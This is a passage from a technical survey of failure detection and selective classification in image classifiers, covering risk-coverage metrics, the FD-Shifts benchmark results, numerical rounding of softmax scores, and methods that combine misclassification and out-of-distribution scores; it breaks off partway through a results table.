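*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) still uses e-AURC rather than the AUGRC to judge the confidence scores of programs that detect malicious Android apps. In this setting, a confident error can mean that nobody reviews a malicious app. The program with the highest F1, a common measure that counts both missed malware and false alarms, never had the best e-AURC.

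The AURC's extra weight on confident errors can suit a system that accepts only its most confident predictions and so rejects the errors ranked lower. But the AURC also averages over coverages that the user will never choose, so it measures such a system only indirectly. A hospital that plans to accept about 80% of predictions can compare selective risk at 80% coverage directly. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside the AURC. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, calculated only over the relevant range of coverage.

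Papers currently use different metrics. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports both AUROC_f and AURC, so readers can see whether a difference in AURC comes with a difference in ranking. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses the AUGRC and warns that how the curve is summed can change a comparison. For system A, joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.115, while averaging the ten values gives 0.130. The difference is the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions, so with thousands of pictures it is negligible unless two classifiers are almost tied.

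Li and colleagues address test sets that mix known and new classes. Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, they keep misclassified pictures of known classes in the set. They also use two confidence scores, one for whether the picture belongs to a known class and one for whether the answer is right. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds. The first of their two measures, DS-F1, is the highest value of this ratio over all pairs of thresholds:

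2 × right predictions accepted ÷ (all predictions accepted + all pictures of known classes)

In the earlier batch of 10,000 pictures, 9,500 belonged to known classes. The system accepted 8,700 predictions, of which 8,200 were right. The ratio is (2 × 8,200) ÷ (8,700 + 9,500), or 90.1%.

Their second measure, DS-AURC, defines coverage as the share of known-class pictures that the system accepts. At each coverage level, it takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves, counting accepted pictures from new classes as errors. New-class pictures therefore affect the error rate but not coverage. If the batch had contained twice as many new-class pictures and the system had accepted the same share of them, coverage would have stayed at 89.5%, but the error rate among accepted predictions would have risen from 5.7% to 7.9%.

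A joint measure can settle a comparison when separate measures disagree. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 classifier in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but it had a worse AURC on familiar pictures. The standard classifier scored better on both joint measures, at least for the mix of pictures in that test.

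DS-F1 and DS-AURC give optimistic results, however, because their thresholds are chosen using the correct answers for the test pictures. Adding a second score can therefore never make either result worse. In one experiment, the best pair of thresholds for the test set gave a DS-F1 of 31.9%, but a pair chosen beforehand, using a different set of new classes, gave 26.0%. That was still slightly better than single thresholds chosen the same way, which gave 24.4% and 24.9%.

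If predictions are labelled only right or wrong, none of these measures accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one gives its most serious errors much higher confidence. The same argument applies to the AUGRC with right-or-wrong labels. Suppose two tumour classifiers each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, with errors at ranks 2 and 9. One misses a tumour at rank 2 and raises a false alarm at rank 9, and the other does the reverse. Their AURC and AUGRC are the same, although the first classifier's missed tumour is far more likely to be accepted.

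Generalized risk lets the developer replace the failure label with a cost. If a missed tumour has a cost of 10 and a false alarm has a cost of 1, the area under the curve is 0.865 with the missed tumour at rank 2 and 0.235 with it at rank 9. The hospital would still have to decide whether a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

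## What tests across all three sources have found

In the FD-Shifts benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat the classifier's own top probability across all three sources of error. They describe the benchmark as the first to compare scores from the separate research fields on all three.

### How FD-Shifts works

The benchmark has six training datasets and 23 tests. Six tests use familiar images, six use covariate shift, four use near new-class shift and seven use far new-class shift.

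| Training data | Covariate shift | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | New camera sites | Held-out classes | None |
| BREEDS | Unseen varieties | None | None |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | None | None |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions, unseen varieties | CIFAR-10 | House numbers, TinyImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruptions | CIFAR-100 | House numbers, TinyImageNet |
| SVHN (house numbers) | None | Held-out digits | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |

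For the held-out tests, the researchers removed a random 40% of the classes from training and used them as new classes, drawing a different 40% for each run.

The tests covered two types of classifier. The first was convolutional networks, which were small by current standards: a ResNet-50 for the first three collections, a VGG-13 for the two CIFAR sets and an even smaller network for the house numbers. The second was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on each collection. BREEDS is built from ImageNet, so the transformer's pretraining probably included the varieties that were supposed to be unseen.

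The tests on the convolutional networks compared 12 scores: the top probability, the maximum logit, the entropy of the class probabilities, five scores based on Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per picture, ConfidNet, two scores from Deep Gamblers, and a method from *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018), in which the network learns to output its own confidence. The tests on the transformer compared nine: the first eight of these and Mahalanobis distance, then the state of the art for detecting new classes with transformers.

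They trained most classifiers five times and averaged the results. They trained the convolutional network for Camelyon17 ten times because its results varied widely, and the one for BREEDS only twice. They also checked that they had not weakened the competing methods. For example, their Deep Gamblers classifier had an error rate of 4.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.1% in the original work.

### Top probability against Mahalanobis distance

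The best score depends on the source of error, most clearly in the transformer results. The table gives AURC times 1,000, and lower values are better.

| Training data | Test pictures | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Familiar | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| BREEDS | Unseen varieties | 105 | 159 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions (average) | 69.0 | 83.4 |
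| iWildCam | Held-out classes (near) | 267 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 238 | 219 |
| SVHN | Held-out digits (near) | 147 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (far) | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (far) | 456 | 470 |

The top probability won all 12 tests that had no new classes. Mahalanobis distance won eight of the 11 tests that did.

These differences are easier to judge against the best possible values. On the unseen varieties of BREEDS, the classifier was right 75.9% of the time, so a perfect ranking would give about 32 and a random one 241. The top probability is 73 above the perfect value and Mahalanobis distance is 127 above it. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, a perfect ranking would give about 189, and the top probability is 49 above that and Mahalanobis distance 30. Switching from the top probability to Mahalanobis distance would therefore improve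 the result by 19 on the new classes but worsen it by 54 on the unseen varieties.

A plausible reason is that an image of an ape misclassified as a bear often has features close to those of an average bear. The image is then close to the nearest class centre, so Mahalanobis distance gives the wrong answer a high confidence score. The top probability can still be low if the image lies near the boundary between the two classes.

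Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage of OOD-detection methods vanishes on near new classes, except for Mahalanobis distance on house numbers. But in their own results, Mahalanobis distance ranked first of the nine scores by AURC on three of the four near tests (CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and house numbers) and last on the fourth, iWildCam. It also ranked first on both tests of CIFAR classifiers with TinyImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues count TinyImageNet as a far set for these classifiers, but Yang, Zhou and Liu's full-spectrum benchmark counts it as near for CIFAR-10.

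These first-place rankings are not very reliable. In a separate check of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 91.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The top probability averaged 89.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. The two-point gap is small compared with that variation, and five runs are too few to tell which method is better.

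Mahalanobis distance's last place on iWildCam looks more reliable, since its AUROC was 71.3% and every other score had at least 84%. The order of the other scores depended on how the test treated misclassified familiar pictures. When the researchers removed these pictures, as they recommend, entropy had the best AUROC and the dropout version of the maximum logit came eighth. When they kept the pictures and counted them as normal, the dropout version came first and entropy came seventh.

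### What the headline result covers

No score beat the softmax baseline across the whole set of tests, though other scores won many individual tests. The three specially trained methods, ConfidNet, the Deep Gamblers reserve and DeVries and Taylor's, each did badly on at least one test. On familiar wildlife photographs, ConfidNet had an AURC of 143, compared with 62 for the top softmax probability. On unseen varieties in CIFAR-100, the Deep Gamblers reserve had 376, compared with 230.

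The "softmax baseline" is also really two scores: the top probability from one run of the network, and the top probability after averaging many dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues count a test in the baseline's favour if either version is at or near the top. A developer has to pick one in advance, and the better choice depends on the network:

| Classifier | Familiar tests where dropout averaging was better | Covariate-shift tests where it was better |
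|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Transformer | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

On the transformer, dropout averaging usually did better on familiar pictures but worse after every covariate shift, so choosing between the two versions using familiar pictures would usually have misled a developer. In the worst case, the new hospital in Camelyon17, AURC was 304 with dropout averaging and 62.5 without it. Most of this gap came from the classifier's accuracy, which was 60.5% with dropout averaging and 83.4% without it. The averaging itself may not be the cause, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each version separately, using familiar pictures.

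The choice of classifier often affected the results more than the choice of confidence score. On familiar CIFAR-100 pictures, the AURC of the 12 scores on the convolutional network ranged from 66 to 91, while the top probability on the transformer had an AURC of 14. The ranking was only slightly better on the transformer (an AUROC_f of 90.3%, compared with 87.4%), but the transformer's accuracy was much higher (91.6%, compared with 75.1%). The transformer had the lower AURC on every collection except iWildCam. The comparison favors the transformer, because the convolutional networks were small and had not been pre-trained on ImageNet, but it still shows that replacing a weak classifier can prevent far more silent failures than replacing its confidence score.

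Jaeger and colleagues also looked at some of the most confident mistakes. On familiar pictures from BREEDS, these included a bird in front of a monitor and a vehicle behind a fence. "Monitor" and "fence" belong to other classes on the list, so the classifier may have named something that is in the picture. The classifier also identified raccoons correctly in two photographs that showed their faces in full view, but its confidence was among the lowest for any correct prediction. The researchers suspect that the network was relying on the background.

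### Better ranking, more silent failures

ConfidNet ranked errors better than dropout averaging but lost to it once accuracy counted as well. These are the results for the convolutional network:

| | ConfidNet, CIFAR-10 | Dropout averaging, CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet, CIFAR-100 | Dropout averaging, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 94.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| AUROC_f | 94.2% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
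| AURC × 1,000 | 5.32 | 5.23 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| AUGRC × 1,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 57 | 53 |

The last row applies the AUGRC formula to the accuracy and AUROC_f in the rows above. AUGRC ranks the methods in the same order as AURC, so a few very confident errors did not cause the reversal. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet lets through about 57 silent failures per 1,000 pictures, averaged over all thresholds, and dropout averaging lets through about 53. On CIFAR-10, the difference is too small to matter.

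On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet clearly improved the ranking for a convolutional network with 73.3% accuracy, with an AURC of 72.7 compared with 77.4 for the top probability (lower is better). But the researchers also trained a plain network without dropout, which reached 75.1% accuracy, and its top probability had an AURC of 70.2. Raising accuracy by about two points therefore reduced AURC more than adding a second network trained to predict failures.

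### Probabilities rounded to exactly 1

Jaeger and colleagues found by accident that the softmax baseline is often computed badly. Their experiments produced terabytes of output, so they tried saving the logits as 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. This made the ranking by top probability much worse. Going back to 32 bits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with fixed precision, and at 32 bits they round a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when the higher logit leads by about 17. The required lead is about 8 at 16 bits and about 37 at 64 bits.

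If a classifier correctly calls one picture an ape with a lead of 30 points and wrongly calls another an ape with a lead of 18, the first should rank higher. But in 32-bit arithmetic both scores round to exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them.

Vision transformers suffer most because they are so confident. These are the results for the transformer on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, where its accuracy was 98.8%:

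| Precision | Predictions affected by rounding | AUROC_f | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC_f of 90.4% and an AURC of 1.48 on the same test. A researcher who used the default precision would therefore have ranked it above the top probability, which is actually better. On familiar BREEDS pictures, 32-bit rounding lowered the transformer's AUROC_f from 94.4% to 88.9%. The convolutional networks' results hardly changed between 32 and 64 bits.

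Developers can easily fix this rounding problem by converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, as Jaeger and colleagues did for all their main results, or by dividing the logits by a temperature so that fewer probabilities round to 1. Any claim that a new score beats softmax on a vision transformer depends on whether the researchers took one of these steps.

### Medical images

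Camelyon17, the collection of lymph node slides, is the medical part of FD-Shifts. With the convolutional network, AURC times 1,000 was:

| Score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 10.1 | 143 |
| Dropout averaging | 6.9 | 151 |
| ConfidNet | 5.0 | 132 |
| Deep Gamblers, reserve | 4.1 | 218 |
| Deep Gamblers, top probability with dropout | 4.3 | 273 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 33.8 | 282 |

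A hospital that chose a method by testing it on its own slides would have picked the Deep Gamblers reserve, which did much worse than the top probability at the new hospital. ConfidNet beat the top probability, the plain baseline, in both columns, although results on this collection vary a lot between training runs.

Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical data sets in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. For errors on familiar pictures, none of the more advanced scores consistently beat the softmax baseline. Bungert and colleagues (2023) also tested the other failure sources in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Bungert and colleagues found that no score beat the top probability across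 all failure sources.

*A Systematic Analysis* also cites OpenMIBOOD (2025), a medical benchmark that tests only outlier detection. A different type of score does best on it, one based on the network's features. This matches FD-Shifts, where Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based score, was strong on new classes and weak elsewhere. A hospital may need a different score for catching slides of the wrong organ than for catching tumours the classifier missed.

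### Newer challengers to the baseline

Later work has produced many more scores and training methods. *A Systematic Analysis* compares existing scores under FD-Shifts' protocol. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) proposes a new way to train classifiers. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, propose a score for vision-language models. None of the three covers every source of error in its main comparison:

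| Work | Sources in the main comparison | Result against the top probability |
|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Analysis* | Inlier errors, new classes | No clear winner over it on inlier errors; other scores lead on new classes |
| *Typicalness-Aware Learning* | Inlier errors, new classes | Better on both together |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors on listed classes, including satellite images | Fewer errors overall, but little or no gain in ranking on most sets |

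*A Systematic Analysis* compared 22 scores under one protocol. It trained VGG-13 networks and vision transformers on four collections, with five random starts for each combination. For each kind of test, it identified the best score and those that were statistically indistinguishable from it.

For errors on familiar pictures, these leading groups consisted mainly of the top probability and other scores computed from the class probabilities, with both types of network. Other scores led for new classes. The study's results on inlier errors therefore match those of FD-Shifts, and its results on new classes are more complete, but it cannot show whether the leading scores for new classes would perform well on slides from a new hospital.

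Being in a leading group is stronger evidence than being left out of one. The researchers first made many pairwise comparisons without adjusting for their number. After they adjusted, every group kept its members, but they could no longer rule out some of the scores they had excluded.

Mahalanobis distance might have done poorly in FD-Shifts because the benchmark used its original version. The later version, which rescales the feature vectors, beat the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on transformers, but it rarely reached a leading group. Another modification, which keeps only the directions in which the training features vary most, improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on the convolutional networks but did not put it in any leading group.

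As the study follows FD-Shifts' protocol, rounding probably did not hold back its softmax scores.

**Typicalness-aware learning (TAL)** is based on the idea that atypical training images make networks overconfident. For an image of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse", a reasonable confidence might be 50%, but ordinary training keeps pushing the network's confidence towards 100%.

Training can raise the probability of "horse" in two ways. It can make the logits larger overall, or it can change their proportions, which researchers call the direction of the logit vector. TAL aims to keep the direction meaningful as a measure of confidence, so it puts less pressure on the direction for odd pictures:

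1. Compute the mean and variance of a training picture's features.
2. Compare them with those of up to 20,000 recent pictures that the network classified correctly, and find the closest match.
3. Turn the distance into a typicalness value τ, which is 1 for the most typical picture in the batch and 0 for the least typical.
4. Rescale the logit vector to a length T, where T = 10 + (1 − τ) × 90.
5. Calculate the loss from the rescaled logits and give it weight τ. Give the ordinary loss weight 1 − τ.

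For example, logits of (6, 2, 3) have a length of √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. If the picture is typical, T is 10 and the rescaled logits are (8.6, 2.9, 4.3). The first class gets 98.3%, so training can still lower the loss by improving the direction. If T is close to 100, the first class gets almost 100%, so training can barely lower the loss further. After training, the confidence score is the largest logit divided by the vector's length, here 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86.

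The main test mixes equal numbers of familiar and outlier pictures and counts both misclassified familiar pictures and all outliers as failures. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as the outliers, AURC times 1,000 was:

| Network | Top probability | TAL | FMFP | TAL and FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 376 | 348 | 345 | 321 |
| Wide ResNet | 321 | 303 | 290 | 278 |
| DenseNet | 334 | 326 | 315 | 297 |

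TAL beat the top probability in every test. The gain is larger than it looks because half the pictures are outliers, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 270 on the ResNet-110. Compared with the top probability, TAL removed about a quarter of the AURC above that minimum. The networks are convolutional, so rounding is unlikely to explain the difference.

But FMFP, an earlier training method that also raises accuracy, did better than TAL alone on all three networks. The abstract's claim of an improvement of more than 5% over the state of the art on CIFAR-100 holds only for the two methods combined, and not on the Wide ResNet, where the improvement was below 5%. On familiar pictures alone, adding TAL to FMFP worsened AURC on every network, raising it from 70 to 73 on the ResNet-110.

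TAL also improved a ResNet-50's results on ImageNet, lowering AURC from 351 to 338 with Textures as the outliers and from 327 to 289 with pictures from WILDS. If the WILDS sample included wildlife photographs, some of the supposed outliers may have shown animals that belong to ImageNet's classes, which would make the second result less reliable.

**Concept-based detection** replaces the class names given to CLIP with descriptions of visible features. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the system checks a picture for "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" as well as "camel". They call their method ORCA. It works as follows:

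1. A language model, GPT-3.5, suggests visible features for each class, and the researchers keep K of them per class.
2. CLIP measures how similar the picture is to every feature description of every class.
3. The system takes the K most similar descriptions.
4. The class with the most descriptions among them is the answer, and its share of the K places is the confidence score.

A second version gives higher-ranked descriptions more weight. With K = 3, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the top two descriptions belong to "camel" and the third to "horse", the confidence in "camel" is 0.67 in the simple version and 0.78 in the weighted one. If the "horse" description ranks first instead, the weighted confidence in "camel" drops to 0.56.

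With ten descriptions per class, the simple version can produce at most ten different confidence values, so many pictures tie and a developer cannot set the threshold finely.

Nguyen and colleagues compare ORCA with the top probability in two settings. In one, CLIP uses only the class names. In the other, it averages its similarity to the same kind of feature descriptions for each class. The second comparison is the fairer one, because it isolates ORCA's way of scoring from the benefit of better descriptions. For the weighted version and the ViT-B/32 model:

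| Test set | Measure | Names, top probability | Descriptions, top probability | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 58.4% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet | AUROC_f | 79.4% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet | AUGRC × 1,000 | 137 | 112 | 112 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Accuracy | 41.1% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | AUROC_f | 76.4% | 73.9% | 77.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | AUGRC × 1,000 | 230 | 198 | 181 |

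The AUGRC rows were again calculated from the formula. On ImageNet, nearly all the improvement comes from the descriptions, which make CLIP more accurate. Once CLIP has them, the older top-probability score does as well as ORCA. On EuroSAT, ORCA's scoring helps, but the classifier is still wrong on half the pictures.

The results on RESISC45, a second set of satellite images, are more mixed than the paper's text suggests. Nguyen and colleagues write that the weighted version beat every baseline on every measure for both satellite sets. With ViT-B/32 on RESISC45, however, the top probability had a slightly better AUROC_f (78.4% against 78.2%) when CLIP averaged several phrasings of each class name. ORCA was more accurate in that test (59.1% against 56.7%), so it would still leave fewer silent failures.

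Rounding is less of a concern with CLIP than with ordinary vision transformers. CLIP's logits are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, so at 32 bits one class would have to lead by about 0.17 in similarity before its probability rounded to 1. At 16 bits, a lead of about 0.08 would be enough, so anyone who uses that precision to save memory should convert the logits to 32 bits before computing the baseline.

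## Rejecting for more than one reason, and telling the reasons apart

A wildlife camera's software may need to withhold an answer because the classifier has probably confused an ape with a bear, or because the animal is probably neither. Few scores detect both cases well, as FD-Shifts showed by comparing Mahalanobis distance with the top probability. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine two estimates in one decision.

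### The combined rejection rule

Let q be the probability that a picture shows a new class, and r the probability that the classifier is wrong if the picture shows a known one. Every answer about a new class is wrong, so the probability of an error is:

(1 − q) × r + q

If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the system should reject the picture when this probability is higher than d. When q is 0, this is Chow's rule. With a rejection cost of 0.2, four invented pictures give these results:

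| Picture | r | q | Error probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of an odd-looking animal | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.335 | Reject |
| Slightly blurred ape | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.167 | Accept |
| Dark fur behind leaves | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.406 | Reject |
| Clear ape in unusual light | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.118 | Accept |

A score that tracks only r ranks the odd-looking animal as safer than the blurred ape, so any threshold that accepts the ape also accepts the odd-looking animal. A score that tracks only q ranks the fur behind leaves as safer than the ape in unusual light, so any threshold that accepts that ape also accepts the fur.

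One threshold is enough for both jobs if it is applied to the error probability itself. Li, Sha and colleagues, whose joint measures use a separate threshold for each of two scores, argue that a single number can hardly do both, which is true of the usual scores. But separate thresholds are a cruder rule than one threshold on the error probability. For example, a system that accepts pictures with r up to 0.15 and q up to 0.10 accepts a picture with exactly those values, whose error probability is 0.235, but rejects one with an r of 0.01 and a q of 0.18, whose error probability is only 0.188.

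### Why known classes cannot supply q

The probability of a new class follows from Bayes' rule:

q ÷ (1 − q) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [p_new(x) ÷ p_known(x)]

Here π is the share of new-class pictures in the stream, and p_new(x) and p_known(x) are the probabilities of picture x among new and known classes. Training pictures carry information about p_known(x) but not about π or p_new(x). If 5% of the stream shows new classes, then with the same training pictures, q could be 0.5% if x is a tenth as probable among new classes as among known ones, or 34% if it is ten times as probable.

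Softmax probabilities cannot fill the gap, because they are calculated on the assumption that the image shows a known class. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) give an example of this problem in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. In a two-class version of their example, one picture has a 50% chance of showing an ape and a 50% chance of showing a bear. Another has a 98% chance of showing a meerkat and a 1% chance each of showing an ape or a bear. An ideal classifier of apes and bears gives both pictures a top probability of 50%, so no threshold on that probability can separate them.

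Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove a more general limit. Without assumptions about the data, no algorithm that learns only from known classes can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best rule, however many pictures it has. The theorem covers every possible new class, including ones that look almost exactly like a known class, so a method can still work well on new classes that look unusual.

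### Multiplying two scores

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) named the combined problem SCOD, short for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The aim is to accept correct predictions on known classes and reject everything else.

A score that is better at detecting new classes can be worse at rejecting new classes and misclassified pictures together. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the energy score separated pictures of those classes from iNaturalist pictures better than the top probability did. But the gain came from misclassified pictures of the 200 classes, whose scores moved closer to those of correctly classified ones. Energy was no better at separating correctly classified pictures from iNaturalist pictures, and much worse at separating them from misclassified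 ones.

Their own method, SIRC, keeps the top probability as the main score and reduces it when a second score, s, is unusually low:

combined score = −(1 − top probability) × (1 + exp(−b × (s − a)))

The score s is either the sum of the absolute feature values or a residual, which measures how much of a picture's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The constants are computed from known-class pictures, with a equal to the mean of s minus three standard deviations and b equal to 1 divided by the standard deviation.

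Suppose s has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a is 35 and b is 0.2. A picture with a top probability of 0.90 and an s of 50 gets a combined score of −0.105. If its s is 30 instead, its combined score is −0.372, the same as that of a picture with an s of 50 and a top probability of about 0.65.

SIRC consistently matched or beat the top probability across several convolutional networks and many sets of new classes, while existing OOD detectors did not. But because SIRC combines its two scores by multiplication, it has little effect on very confident answers. With a top probability of 0.999 and an s of 30, the score is −0.004, which is still higher than the −0.010 of a typical picture with a top probability of 0.99. A meerkat misclassified with that much confidence is therefore accepted unless its features are extremely unusual.

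### Adding them instead

Dividing the combined rule by 1 − q shows that the best rule is a sum. The system should reject when:

r + (1 − d) × q ÷ (1 − q) > d

By Bayes' rule, q ÷ (1 − q) is a constant times the ratio p_new(x) ÷ p_known(x). The system therefore only needs to compare a weighted sum of r and this ratio with one threshold.

Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule of this form for a system that can reject only a limited share of pictures. Franc and colleagues reached it from another objective. They require the system to accept at least a share t of known-class pictures, and then minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on those pictures and the share of new-class pictures accepted. If α is the weight on new classes, the best score is:

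r + [α × t ÷ (1 − α)] × p_new(x) ÷ p_known(x)

With equal weights and a t of 0.9, the ratio gets a weight of 0.9. In this version, the developer still needs the ratio but does not need to know π, which usually changes over time.

One solution is to plug existing scores into the sum and hope that they behave like r and the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tried this with the top probability and the same second scores as SIRC. They measured a joint risk, averaged over different rejection rates, in which accepting a new-class picture counts three times as much as accepting an ordinary error. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the new ones, the risk was 0.318 for the top probability, 0.270 for SIRC with the residual and 0.204 for the sum with the residual. But on textures, the sum with the residual had a higher risk than the top probability, 0.461 compared with 0.350.

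The ImageNet results were just as uneven. The sum with the residual beat the top probability on five of eight sets of new classes and did worse on the other three. The sum with the feature total did worse on all eight. The theory explains how to combine two good estimates, but it doesn't prevent a bad estimate from making the combined score worse.

### Learning the ratio from pictures in use

A deployed system receives new-class pictures mixed with known ones, and nobody needs to label them to learn from them. POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, uses such a mixture:

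1. Train the classifier on labelled pictures as usual, and estimate r as 1 minus the top probability.
2. Record unlabelled pictures from actual use.
3. Train a second classifier, on the features of the first, to tell the labelled pictures from the unlabelled ones.
4. Convert its output into the ratio, allowing for the known-class pictures in the unlabelled group.
5. Add r and the weighted ratio, and set the threshold so that the system accepts the required share of known-class pictures.

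Step 4 is the difficult one. Suppose the two groups are equally large and half of the unlabelled pictures show new classes. If the second classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of being unlabelled, the odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. A picture that can only show a known class should get a one-third chance of being unlabelled, since known-class pictures are twice as common in the labelled group, and its ratio is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The chance of being labelled should therefore never exceed two thirds. Ordinary logistic regression has no such ceiling, so Franc and colleagues added a term for it and estimated its value from the data. The ceiling also gives the share of unlabelled pictures that show new classes.

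They tested the method with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the weighted error from their objective as a percentage (lower is better), with equal weights and averaged over all required shares of known-class pictures.

| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC with an existing gradient score | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
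| Learned ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC with the learned ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Sum with the learned ratio (POSCOD) | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The learned ratio alone did worse than the top probability on four of the five sets, because it doesn't indicate which familiar pictures the classifier gets wrong. Adding it to r cut the error by 41% to 64%. How the scores were combined also mattered, but the sum's advantage depended on a good estimate of the ratio. With ordinary logistic regression in step 3, SIRC beat the sum on iNaturalist, 4.34 to 5.15 (lower is better).

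These results are impressive, but the test favoured the method. The unlabelled mixture contained outliers from the same collection as the test pictures, so the second classifier had already learned from the kind of picture it needed to detect. Narasimhan and colleagues, who also trained a method on unlabelled mixtures, tested it with and without this advantage, using textures as the new classes. When the mixture contained textures, their trained method had a risk of 0.218, compared with 0.318 for the best sum of existing scores. When the mixture contained random web images instead, the trained method had a slightly higher risk than the sum, 0.249 compared with 0.241. A camera's classifier can therefore learn to reject meerkats if the camera has already photographed many of them, but this training helps less with an animal it has not yet photographed, such as a porcupine.

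Covariate shift may also make the system reject apes that it classifies correctly. If the unlabelled pictures come from winter and the labelled ones from summer, the second classifier can tell the two sets apart by the snow. The ratio then rises for apes in snow as well as for meerkats.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) avoids separating new classes from other shifts. It builds its rule on two distributions, one for inputs the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong, whatever the reason. This matches the failure rule, but it still requires an estimate of what the wrongly classified inputs will look like. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) relies on known-class data. Its system, EGUR-A, checks whether a picture has enough in common with the class the classifier proposes, and combines this evidence with a general measure of unfamiliarity.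 Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to the top probability helped considerably on far new classes but very little on near ones. The ratio is also hardest to estimate for near new classes, since a picture of one can be nearly as probable among the known classes as among new ones.

### When training on outliers harms the classifier

The methods above leave the classifier unchanged or train its rejector alongside it. Outlier exposure instead trains the classifier itself to spread its probabilities evenly across classes on outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy under covariate shift. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied this drop in more detail.

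A network has no separate instructions for meerkats and for apes in fog. If training makes it unsure about unfamiliar animals in general, it may become unsure about the foggy ape too. Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the loss under covariate shift:

loss on shifted pictures ≥ C − √2 × √(loss on outliers − log K) − 2D

K is the number of classes, C is a constant, and D measures how differently the available networks can behave on shifted pictures and on outliers. The loss on outliers is lowest, at log K, when the network gives every class the same probability. In the two-class network from the earlier airplane example, lowering this loss from 1.97 to 0.69 raises the limit by about 1.6.

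The formula supports the explanation but does not prove that accuracy must fall. If D is large, the limit may be below zero and therefore uninformative. The loss also depends on the probability assigned to the right class, which can drop while still being the highest.

Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the test pictures and compared ordinary training with training on outliers. The last column gives the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

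| Known classes | Training | Familiar accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
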